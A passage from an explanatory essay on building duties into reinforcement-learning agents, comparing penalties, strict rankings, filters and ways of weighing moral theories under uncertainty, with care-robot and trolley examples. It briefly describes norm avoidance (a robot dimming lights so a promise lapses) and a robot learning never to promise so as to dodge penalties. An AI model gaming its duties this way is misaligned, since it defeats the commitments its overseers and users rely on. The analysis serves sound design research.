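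With three residents to share the dose, all of these designs make the robot keep its promise to A. They behave differently in other cases:

| Situation | Penalty of 10 | Strict ranking | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three residents could share the dose | KEEP | KEEP | KEEP |
| Five residents could share the dose | SHARE | KEEP | KEEP |
| Helping a resident who has collapsed brings a 1 in 1,000 risk of breaking the promise | Helps | Doesn't help | Depends on the risk it permits |
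| The robot has promised the same dose to two people | Takes the highest score after penalties | Breaks as few promises as possible | Has no action left |

### What a penalty can buy

In the dose table, SHARE scores 9.9 and KEEP scores 7.2, so any penalty above 2.7 for breaking the promise makes the robot keep it. A penalty of 10 lowers SHARE to −0.1. But if the dose were strong enough to give five residents the same relief of 4.5 each, SHARE would score 22.5 − 3.6 − 10 = 8.9, and the robot would break its promise. With n people sharing, the penalty has to exceed 4.5n − 10.8, which is 164.7 in a home with 39 residents besides A.

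The builder could set the penalty at a million points so that the number of sharers would no longer be a concern. However, the robot multiplies the penalty by the probability of a breach, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of breaking a promise would subtract 1,000 points from an action's score, more than almost any relief the robot could bring would add. The robot might also learn never to make promises, since it would then never incur the penalty, and A would have no promise to rely on.

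A moderate penalty deals with risk more sensibly. With a penalty of 10, the same small risk lowers the score by only 0.01 points, so the robot helps the resident who has collapsed. The builder can also set a larger penalty for breaking a promise about pain relief than for breaking one about tea. It is hard to find a number large enough to outweigh what the robot would gain by breaking its promises, but small enough to leave the robot useful.

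### Calculating a large enough weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show how to calculate such a number, using a method they call *ethical embedding*. The agent has a task with its own reward, and the builder adds an ethical reward with two parts. One part subtracts 1 whenever the agent breaks a norm. The other adds up to 1 for a praiseworthy action, which may be a good deed that no norm requires. The agent learns from

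task reward + w × ethical reward

and the method finds how large the weight w must be.

Their test environment is the Public Civility Game. An agent walking to its destination finds rubbish in its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another walker, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent earns 20 for being at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. Hitting the walker costs it 1 in ethical reward, and using the bin earns it 1. The calculation then has three steps:

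1. Find the policies that are best for at least one positive value of w.
2. Pick out the policy with the most ethical reward, and the runner-up.
3. Find the value of w at which the most ethical policy overtakes the runner-up.

In the game, the first step finds three policies. Their totals are small because a discount factor of 0.7 shrinks later rewards.

| Policy | Task reward | Ethical reward | Best when w is |
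|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm against hitting the walker | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last policy scores higher than the second when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, which means w must exceed 7. As w rises, each new top-scoring policy has a higher ethical reward than the one before, so the last policy to be outscored is always the one with the second-highest ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1, and an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning learned to use the bin.

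They also prove that a large enough weight always exists if the environment has a finite number of states and actions, and if at least one policy breaks no norms while earning as much reward for praiseworthy actions as any policy could. Every policy that is best under the resulting reward is then ethical in this sense, and does as well at the task as any ethical policy can.

The proof works because a finite environment has a finite number of fixed policies, and each unethical one has a limited advantage in task reward and a definite shortfall in ethical reward. Dividing the advantage by the shortfall gives the weight needed to beat that policy, and the largest of these weights is enough to beat them all. If any number of people could share the dose, there would be no largest weight, because each extra person would add 4.5 to the unethical policy's advantage.

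Small risks create the same difficulty. If an act gains one unit of welfare and has a probability q of breaking a norm, w has to exceed 1/q to prevent it. Some finite w is large enough in a finite environment, which has a smallest q, but not in a world with ever smaller risks. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier result that no finite penalty can express an absolute duty. The agent would still accept a small enough risk of a breach for some benefit, but its environment contains no such trade. The builder has to recalculate w if the home takes in more residents or starts using a new drug.

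The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may fail to learn. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, points out that no learning method based on deep neural networks is certain to find the best policy, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them. He also reports a second test, in which a chatbot surveying someone who is playing a video game should avoid interrupting the play. A weight of about 0.49 was enough in that test. The weight depends on how tempting the wrong act is and on the units the designer chose, so the difference between the two tests doesn't mean that civility matters fourteen times as much as respect for a player's attention.

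The second condition excludes some of the hardest cases. If the robot has promised one dose to two people, every policy breaks a norm and the theorem doesn't apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set true dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if there are good reasons for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. Their standard is also demanding, since an agent that earns 95% of the available praise counts as unethical. Rodríguez Soto replies that designers should leave optional good deeds out of the ethical reward, but then an agent has no ethical incentive to do them.

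### Strict rankings and tiny risks

A strict ranking needs no weight. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an agent that learns two separate tables, one for the violations it expects to commit and one for its ordinary reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one among them with the most reward. In one example, an automated taxi is about to collect a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

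| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to a parking place at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a million. For the same reason, a care robot with a strict ranking keeps its promise to A no matter how many people could share the dose. The robot can also always choose an action, because if every action breaks a duty, it chooses among those that break the fewest.

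The strict ranking causes trouble when violations are uncertain. Alcaraz gives a second example, in which a safe action earns 10 and another earns 15 but has 0.2 expected violations. Under the strict ranking, the agent chooses the safe action. It would do the same if the expected violations were one in a billion and the extra reward were somebody's life. Suppose the care robot has promised A the dose at four o'clock and finds another resident on the floor. It won't stop to help if stopping makes it even slightly more likely to be late.

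This would happen constantly, because two real actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. The score, which is meant to break ties, would almost never be needed. Alcaraz notes that learning also adds spurious differences, since an incompletely trained agent may estimate two equally good actions at 0.999 and 0.998 and discard one.

Alcaraz's solution is a tolerance margin. The agent keeps every action whose expected number of violations is within, say, 0.3 of the lowest, then chooses the one with the highest reward. In the second example, it now takes the action that earns 15. The margin makes the agent more flexible, but it stays the same however much the agent stands to gain. A robot with a margin of 0.3 would accept a 25% risk of breaking a promise in order to bring someone a biscuit, yet refuse a 35% risk in order to save a life. The risks can also add up, since ten decisions that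 each add 0.2 expected violations produce two broken promises on average.

Strict rankings are also harder to learn. The Q-learning update relies on the Bellman equation. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this equation doesn't apply to the earlier methods for ranked goals, so those methods were rules of thumb without guarantees. Some of them failed to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu suggest fixes that help in many cases, as well as a different method that adjusts the policy directly.

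An agent that puts duties first can still evade a duty by arranging for it not to apply. In Alcaraz's system, interested parties such as the taxi company and the police supply exceptions to each norm. If lateness excuses speeding, a taxi with the goal of driving fast could benefit from becoming late. If the care robot's promise lapses when A falls asleep, the robot could benefit from dimming the lights to help A fall asleep. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to agents exploiting badly designed rewards.

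### Filters that learn from corrections

A filter can leave the robot with no permitted action, so the designer has to decide what happens when duties conflict. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a filter that learns from corrections how to resolve these conflicts. Their example is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. If it moves onto a square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person into the river. Anyone in the river drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out.

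The robot has two rules. If somebody is on the bridge, it should wait, and if somebody is drowning, it should rescue them. When only one rule applies, the filter permits only moves that could begin to carry out that duty. But if a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water, the rescue requires a step forward and the duty to wait forbids one, so no move satisfies both rules.

The robot then picks one of the rules at random and filters its moves by that rule alone. If it picks waiting, it stays off the bridge and the other person drowns. A *moral judge*, who may be a human or another program, tells the robot what it should have done and why: it should have attempted a rescue, because somebody was drowning. The robot adds this rule if it didn't already have it and ranks it above the rules it had acted on, so in the next such case it attempts a rescue.

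People correct one another in much the same way, and no one has to assign a point value to a drowning. Unlike a Q-learning agent, the robot can also give a reason for what it did.

A single correction applies too broadly. The robot now puts rescue ahead of waiting, however many people are on the bridge and however unlikely the rescue is to succeed. It may also push someone into the river to reach the person who is already there. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, accepts this result and argues that such a robot could be reasoning soundly. The case is milder than the surgeon's because the robot may be able to pull both people out, but the rule doesn't require it to check. A judge could supply a narrower rule that applies only if there is time to save both. But the robot would then need a correction for each distinction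 that matters, and it would receive some of them only after someone had drowned.

Judges may also disagree. If one says that rescue should take priority and another later says that waiting should, the robot ranks each rule above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent corrections to future research. They planned to use a program as the judge in their first version.

Dargasz built the first working agent of this kind and divided the duties between different components. A filter enforces the duty not to push people off the bridge, because it can check that duty one move at a time. A rescue takes a whole sequence of moves, so a separately trained neural network carries it out. Dargasz discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and considers ranking the reasons by expected outcomes. That would probably improve the robot's decisions, but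 it would also bring back the calculation the rules were meant to replace.

### Improving a policy under a duty

A filter can also permit a limited amount of risk. *Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses it to write duties with probabilities attached. For example, a duty might require a robot to have at least an 85% chance of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal.

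They explain why a builder might prefer this to a penalty with the case of a home-care robot. The robot reminds somebody to take their medicine, helps them shower and makes breakfast, and it earns more reward for finishing sooner. The quickest order may be the wrong one, because breakfast should follow the shower on most days, and the medicine should follow breakfast except on days of fasting. Writing a reward that balances all of this is easy to get wrong. Makarova and Abbas leave the reward as it is and state the duty separately. Their algorithm then works as follows:

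1. Start with any policy that satisfies the duty.
2. In each state, work out how likely the robot is to satisfy the duty after each possible action, and remove the actions that fall below the required probability.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
4. Repeat until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Each switch raises the expected reward and preserves the duty. Since there are finitely many policies, the process has to stop. But it may stop at a *local optimum*, a policy that no change in a single state can improve, even when a better policy exists. Suppose the home-care robot would save time by heating the water earlier and moving the shower forward, but would lose time by doing only one of these. The algorithm never finds the better plan, because the first change would lower the expected reward.

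This happened in a test environment with only six states. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm occasionally switch to a random permitted action, which helped it escape. Even with the best setting, it found the best policy under the duty to avoid a hazard in only 42 of 100 runs. In a realistic environment, a builder could be fairly confident that the robot would satisfy its duty, but not that it would do its work as well as the duty allows.

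The algorithm also covers the case in which the filter rules out every action. If the robot can no longer satisfy the duty from its current state, every action becomes permissible. A robot that has already given A's dose away would go back to maximising its reward as though it had never made a promise. Ross would object that it now has a duty of reparation, so it should at least apologise and ask the pharmacy for another dose. The builder would have to write that duty separately.

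The logic, called Expected Act Utilitarianism, derives duties from value, which is odd in a system meant to add duties to a scoring agent. It holds that an agent ought to bring about whatever would be true if it acted optimally, by choosing the action with the highest expected value. On this account, the robot ought to keep its promise to A only because keeping it belongs to the most valuable course of action.

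The robot therefore has two value functions, the reward for its work and a hidden value from which the duty is supposed to follow. It should choose, from the policies that maximise the hidden value, one that earns the most reward for its work. Makarova and Abbas never write down the hidden value, since their algorithm needs only the duty. They also notice that the account may be circular. If no simple reward produces the duty, somebody has to specify which courses of events are best, and the natural way to do that is to state the duty. A deontologist could therefore use the algorithm while rejecting the theory behind it.

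### Threshold duties

Many people think that a promise should outweigh a small gain in welfare but not a life. A *threshold duty* fits this view, because it holds until breaking it would do enough good. In the simplest version, a robot that breaks its promise only when SHARE leads by more than 10 behaves exactly like a robot with a penalty of 10 for breaking promises, so five sharers are enough to make it break its promise too.

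The builder can improve on this by restricting what counts towards the threshold. Suppose the robot may break its promise only if some individual would gain more than A would lose. A would lose 10.8 units, 7.2 from the lost relief and 3.6 from distress. Each sharer would gain only 4.5, so the robot keeps its promise however many sharers there are. But if the dose would spare one resident 50 units of suffering, the robot gives it to that resident.

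Utilitarians will object that the rule ignores large totals. If a thousand people would each gain 10, the robot gives up 10,000 units of welfare to protect A's 10.8. It also treats a gain of 10.7 very differently from a gain of 10.9, although no one could measure pain so finely. Defenders of duties have to accept some arbitrary line, as utilitarians do when they choose a scale for pleasure. A builder could make the line less abrupt by having the robot ask a person about cases close to it.

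A risk limit that applies to each action separately lets the total risk build up. If the robot may take any action with up to a 1% risk of breaking a promise, and it takes 100 independent actions at that limit, it has a 63% chance of breaking at least one promise. The limit should therefore cover the total risk over a whole period, such as a shift.

An average over many shifts won't do either. Suppose a robot keeps every promise on nine shifts and breaks ten promises on the tenth. It averages one broken promise per shift, the same as a robot that breaks exactly one each time. The ten people it let down on the bad shift gain nothing from its good conduct on the others. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, point out that fixed weights and limits on average violations can't tell these robots apart.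 They train an agent on a score for each complete episode of a game:

episode score = g × R − v

Here R is the ordinary reward from the episode and v is the number of violations. The multiplier g is close to 1 while v is within the limit, and close to 0 once v exceeds it. With a limit of one violation and an ordinary reward of 35, an episode with one violation scores about 33.9 and an episode with two scores about −1.9. The agent loses nearly all its reward from any episode that exceeds the limit, so good episodes can't make up for a bad one. In a survival game where killing a harmless animal was a violation, this agent exceeded the limit in 0.4% of episodes. An agent trained with a fixed weight earned a similar reward but exceeded the limit in 13.8% of episodes.

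The formula would need changes before it could control a care robot. Once the robot had broken a second promise, residents' welfare would hardly affect its score, so it would have little reason to help anyone for the rest of the shift. The robot could also improve its score by breaking another promise when total welfare was negative. With a total of −20, one broken promise gives a score of about −21, while two give about −2, because the multiplier removes suffering from the score as well as benefits. This didn't matter in the game, where trained agents typically earned more than 30. A builder could avoid the problem by measuring welfare from a lower baseline, so that totals were never negative, but this would change the robot's behaviour, as it would not if the score were an ordinary sum.

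### Writing a duty as a utility function

Some philosophers claim that any duty can be written as a utility function, which they call *consequentialising*. They take the acts that a moral theory permits and rank outcomes so that those acts produce the best ones. This works for a promise if the description of an outcome includes who did what to whom, and when. An outcome in which the robot keeps its promise can then rank above an otherwise identical one in which it doesn't.

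Singh and colleagues limit violations over a whole episode, but a learning agent needs a reward at each step. They therefore reward the agent with the change in its episode score since the previous step, and let it see its running totals. Without discounting, these rewards add up to exactly the episode score. Because the agent knows how many violations it has already committed, this reward can express the limit, which an ordinary weighted reward can't.

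The claim still has limits. Because of the continuity condition, no ordinary reward can represent an absolute duty when risks can be arbitrarily small. A duty not to break a promise even to prevent further breaches is also hard to represent. The earlier robot broke one promise to avoid breaking two later because its reward added up breaches over time. To prevent this, the builder would need a utility function that counted only today's breach today and only tomorrow's breach tomorrow, so the robot would maximise a different function each day. A filter that checks each act when it arises achieves the same result more simply.

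Where the recipe does work, it shows that a utility function is a flexible format. This doesn't support utilitarianism, just as maximising a reward doesn't make a robot a utilitarian. Duties aren't discredited either, since we can't explain why a duty matters by pointing to a ranking built to match it.

The choice of format still matters in practice, because two robots that make the same choices today may choose differently after an adjustment. Suppose one robot subtracts 10 for breaking a promise and another uses a filter, and both keep their promise to A. An engineer then records the duration of relief in minutes instead of hours, which multiplies every welfare number by 60. SHARE's lead grows from 2.7 to 162, which is more than the penalty of 10, so the first robot now gives the dose to B, C and D. The second still gives it to A.

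## Choosing when it is unclear which moral theory is right

A builder who gives the care robot a penalty or a filter has already decided how much a promise matters, but many builders can't decide that with confidence. They may find utilitarianism more convincing than its rivals and still doubt that a surgeon should kill one patient to save five. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. More facts wouldn't remove it. Even if the robot knew exactly how every resident would feel, its builder could still wonder whether a promise matters in itself.

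One response is to give the utilitarian score only partial weight in the decision. The builder assigns each moral theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with all credences adding up to 1. The robot then calculates an expected value across theories instead of outcomes. It multiplies each theory's score for an action by that theory's credence, adds the results and takes the action with the highest sum. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

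The builder could more simply follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives two reasons against this. Suppose you have a credence of 0.49 that some animal species has moral standing, and you can bring a person a tiny benefit by doing those animals enormous harm. Following the more likely theory means going ahead, which seems reckless. The second reason is that the result depends on how we count theories. If deontology has a credence of 0.6 and utilitarianism 0.4, the builder follows deontology, but if we split deontology into two versions with 0.3 each, the builder follows utilitarianism.

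### The weighted sum in a double trolley case

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) uses a variant of the trolley problem with three options. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. It can also throw a switch that sends the trolley towards two other people, or do nothing. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing the man as much worse than throwing the switch.

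| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Sum at equal credence | Sum with deontological scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

An agent that gives the two theories equal credence throws the switch. Neither theory ranks that option first, but both rank it well above the worst. The agent chooses this compromise whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

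The last column shows the main weakness of the method. Multiplying all the deontological scores by 10 doesn't change how deontology ranks any action or gamble, yet the agent now does nothing. It would throw the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism were above 0.77. Comparing scores between theories is like comparing welfare between people, but harder. Two residents in pain at least have similar bodies, whereas one theory's scores are based on the number of people injured and the other's on something like guilt.

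The theories sometimes have enough in common to set a shared scale. The encyclopedia describes someone who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does too. A unit of welfare can then have the same value under both views. A builder who is torn between utilitarianism and a view like Ross's could also count an hour of relief equally under both, and ask only how much relief would justify breaking a promise. If the answer is 10 units, SHARE's score is 10 lower under the second view. SHARE's lead is 2.7, so the robot keeps its promise to A if its credence in that view is above 0.27. This method gives no answer for an absolute duty, because no amount of relief would justify breaking one.

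### When a tiny credence decides everything

A moral theory that assigns large enough values to actions can determine the result no matter how little anyone believes it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left.

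| Room | Utilitarian score (credence 0.99) | Deontological score (credence 0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory with a credence of 1%. Szabo and colleagues prove that, for any set of theories and any credence above zero, one can add a theory with that credence whose scores determine the ranking. Utilitarianism can also determine the ranking despite a low credence if its sums include all the people who might live in the far future.

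Two proposed remedies come from statistics. For each action, a *trimmed mean* discards the most extreme scores, up to a fixed share of credence at either end, and averages the rest. With that share at 10%, the deontological scores drop out and the robot goes left. A *median* takes the middle score, weighted by credence, which prevents any theory with a credence below one half from dominating through extreme scores. But a theory with a credence above one half then decides every case alone, so a robot built with 51% credence in utilitarianism would kill the patient for the organs.

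Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and lean towards moderate trimming. But the original result may not have been a mistake. If there really is a 1% chance that an act is an atrocity, that seems a good reason to hesitate. The problem with the example seems to be that nobody has justified the figure of −10,000.

### Two ways of voting

Ecoffet and Lehman try to avoid putting moral theories on a common scale. They want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of the scores it gives to actions, and they test two voting systems designed to achieve this.

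In *Nash voting*, a separately trained agent represents each theory. Each agent gets the same number of votes for an episode (one complete run of the task) and can cast them for or against any action at each step. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence of its theory and carries out the action with the highest total. Each agent learns to vote in the way that scores highest under its own theory, given how the others vote. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone.

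*Variance voting* leaves no room for strategy. The program takes each theory's scores, shifts them so that their average is zero, and divides them by their typical spread:

vote for action a = Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(a) is the expected total future score of action a under that theory, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and spread of Qᵢ over the available actions. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies its spread by 10, so its vote stays the same. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that equalising the variance is the most plausible way to give every theory an equal say.

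The program can't learn these values by ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action. When several theories share control, the best next action under one theory may be outvoted. Ecoffet and Lehman show this in a case where a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. Q-learning gave the lie a high utilitarian value because it assumed the push would follow, but the push then lost the next vote. The agent often lied and saved nobody, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Learning from the action the agent actually takes next almost eliminated the problem.

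### What happened in the gridworlds

The experiments took place in *gridworlds*, simple simulated maps of squares. The trolley moved one square per step while the agent walked to the switch or the large man. The number of people on the main track varied from 1 to 10. Ecoffet and Lehman charted what the trained agent did for 300 credences and 300 values of the number of people on the main track.

In the classic trolley case, the agent can only throw the switch, harming one bystander, or do nothing. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people stood on the track, although one would expect utilitarianism to need less credence as that number rose. Each voter had only one decision to influence, so it used all its votes whether two people were at risk or ten. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the second would threaten,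 the voters learned to save votes if the first case was minor, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with one decision, because it measures the spread of scores over all the situations the agent meets. If the number of people on the track is uniformly distributed between 1 and 10, the typical spread is roughly 2.6 for the utilitarian scores and 0.5 for the deontological ones. An agent that gives both theories equal credence should then throw the switch when there are more than about six people.

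Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise in the double trolley case, where it chose only pushing or doing nothing, apart from small irregularities. If the credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the other theory, the utilitarian voter can put its whole budget on pushing, which then leads by 0.2 even if the other voter puts its whole budget against it. With variance voting, the agent threw the switch whenever the credences were fairly close. Nash voting occasionally compromised too, but only after training in which the voters had no information about which theory they were competing against.

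These results illustrate how the methods work but don't measure how often the methods go wrong. Each version was trained once. Nash voting was often unstable, and where its results kept shifting, Ecoffet and Lehman published the chart they judged most representative of the equilibrium.

### An option that neither theory would choose

Variance voting has the same weakness as rescaling residents' welfare, because adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. An example is the classic case with five people on the track, where the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The added option is a button that causes a catastrophe, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The calculation below simplifies the method by treating this as the only situation the agent ever meets, whereas the full method averages the spread over many situations.

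| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Vote without the button | Vote with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.74 |
| Press the button | −300 | −10 | – | −1.41 |

Adding the button changes the agent's choice from throwing the switch to doing nothing, which lets the trolley hit five people, even though the button ranks last under both theories. After rescaling, switching scores only 0.03 higher than doing nothing under utilitarianism, down from 2, while doing nothing scores 0.22 higher than switching under deontology, also down from 2. The agent would now throw the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism were above about 0.89.

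The trained agent showed the same shift over a wide range of credences, while Nash voting was unaffected. A programmer could delete any option that every theory ranks below another. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that this wouldn't solve the general problem, because a third theory with a tiny credence might favour the button, and the programmer would then have to restore it. They suspect that any fix would have side effects, since Arrow's theorem applies to theories as well as to voters.

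The theorem does not apply if the agent picks a theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to its credences, but this method is more dangerous. Even if the only theory that favours pressing the button has a credence of 0.1%, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps.

### Adjusting credences to the situation

All these methods keep the credences fixed while the robot works. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credences should change with the circumstances, and separately for each action.

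| Circumstance | What should lose credence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little time or computing power | Utilitarian calculation | A small robot can't analyse how long a blockade will last |
| Unknown consequences | Utilitarian calculation | The five people on the track may be escaped murderers |
| A new kind of situation | Fixed rules | An ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles |
| A sacrifice beyond what duty requires | The utilitarian demand for it | A car could kill its passenger to spare three pedestrians, but a third option risks only injuries |

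In Szabo and Modgil's main scenario, the firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. The robot has too little time to predict the blockade reliably, so Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian judgement of the left room a reliability of 0.1. One rule multiplies credence by reliability, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. A more cautious rule takes the smaller of credence and reliability, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The credences for the right room don't change, because the robot can predict the outcome there well.

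With utilitarian scores of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and deontological scores of 0 and 3, the cautious rule gives the left room 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient in the right room. The original credences lead to the same choice, with scores of 0.6 and 1.2. The adjustment would change the choice if the deontological score for saving the patient were 1 instead of 3. The right room would then score 0.4 under either set of weights, so the robot would choose the left room under the original credences, where the left scores 0.6, but the right room under the cautious rule, where the left scores 0.2.

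The result is stranger in the second scenario, because the robot chooses the right room although both theories favour the left. The theories are now ordinary utilitarianism, which scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a two-level version, which scores them 4 and 3. The two-level theory's score of 3 comes from a simple rule about saving lives, which a lack of time doesn't affect, so its credence rises to 0.87 for the right room. The credence-weighted sums are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right.

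Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a higher proportion of men than of women, even though women did better within each department, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. But the comparison seems to count against the robot. The overall figure at Berkeley was misleading, so by analogy the robot should trust the ranking that both theories share.

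The result also depends on where zero falls on each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both two-level scores, they become 1 and 0, and the robot goes left by a score of 1 to 0. In an ordinary weighted sum, this subtraction would not change the robot's choice.

A utilitarian will object to the whole approach because ignorance about the blockade is a reason to doubt the forecast, not the theory. Expected-value calculations already account for that ignorance by lowering the probability that the insulin will be needed. Szabo and Modgil could correctly reply that a hurried robot may get that probability wrong too, which is the reason Hare gave for following rules of thumb. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that either of their formulas describes how people adjust their credences or how an agent should.

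### Whether duties come in amounts

Every method so far needs a number for how wrong an act is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Immanuel Kant's ethics doesn't provide one, and doesn't imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Ecoffet and Lehman mention using the Borda count to turn a ranking into points. In the double trolley case, each theory's top option would get 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0, and at equal credence all three options would tie at 1. At any other credence, the agent would push or do nothing, because the case for the compromise depended entirely on the sizes of the scores.

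Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* offers a rule that only requires ranking the possible results. Suppose you have tickets to a game but can't remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house that day. From best to worst, the possible results are keeping a promise, enjoying the game without breaking a promise, painting when you didn't have to, and breaking a promise. If the chance that you promised is 60%, painting gives you a 60% chance of a result at least as good as enjoying the game without breaking a promise, while going to the game gives you only a 40% chance. Painting is also at least as likely to reach every other level of the ranking, so there is no reason to prefer the game. The same holds whenever the chance that you promised is 50% or more.

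A robot that was unsure whether it had promised A the dose could use this rule without anyone having to assign the promise a numerical value. But the rule limits the risk of each act separately, so the total risk can build up over many acts. Tarsney calls his own answer to this problem intuitively imperfect. The rule also requires an agreed ranking of outcomes, and utilitarians and deontologists disagree about how to rank them.

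Some philosophers conclude that moral uncertainty shouldn't affect what anyone ought to do, because an act is right or wrong whatever the agent believes about morality. Even if they are right, their view doesn't help a builder find out which theory to program. A builder who also can't choose between a weighted sum, Nash voting and variance voting as ways of combining theories could assign credences to those methods too, but would then need a rule for combining the methods.

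### Who sets the credences

Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer chooses the credences or takes them from a survey. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) leave the choice to the user. Their system, which they tried on university admissions and loan applications, scores decisions by consequences, duty and virtue. They suggest weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a user who cares mainly about consequences, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for one whose views are closer to medical ethics. The user also decides which facts about an applicant count as morally relevant, and Aijaz and colleagues accept that another user might reasonably decide differently.

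A more empirical method infers the credences from people's choices. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) sorts a population into a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences. The size of a class shows how popular an outlook is, not how likely it is to be right. If 60% of a country approves of something cruel, a survey would give that view a credence of 0.6.

A builder might still prefer popular credences because they seem fairer than private ones. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that using popular credences also requires moral choices about whose views count, how to collect them and which rule combines them. Surveys of the residents, their families and the home's insurers could give the care robot three different sets of credences.

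The exact credence doesn't always matter. In the double trolley case, any credence from 0.25 to 0.75 leads to the same act, and a builder can calculate such a range before the robot starts work. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents with the credences as an input, so a builder can change them later without retraining the agent. Near the edge of a range, a small change in credence is enough to change the act. If breaking the promise to A lowers the score by 10 under the rival view, raising the credence in utilitarianism from 0.7 to 0.75 makes the robot give the dose to B, C and D.

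## Testing scoring agents in simulation and in language models

A builder who has chosen a score, a penalty or a set of credences still has to test how the finished agent behaves. Suppose two care robots each face a hundred afternoons like the one with the last dose, and have promised the dose to A every time. One always shares the dose, producing 990 units of welfare and breaking 100 promises. The other always keeps its promise, producing 720 units and breaking none. A tester who records only total welfare will prefer the first robot, and one who records only broken promises will prefer the second. Neither will notice that the sharing robot's losses all fall on the same resident.

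A test should therefore record at least the total, the duties the agent broke, the commitments it kept, and who bore the losses. Duties and commitments need separate counts because a robot can obey every rule of the home, such as never lying or entering a locked ward, and still fail to give A the promised dose. The 2023 game experiments couldn't separate the total from the duty because cooperation always served both.

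### A rescue vehicle with an assignment

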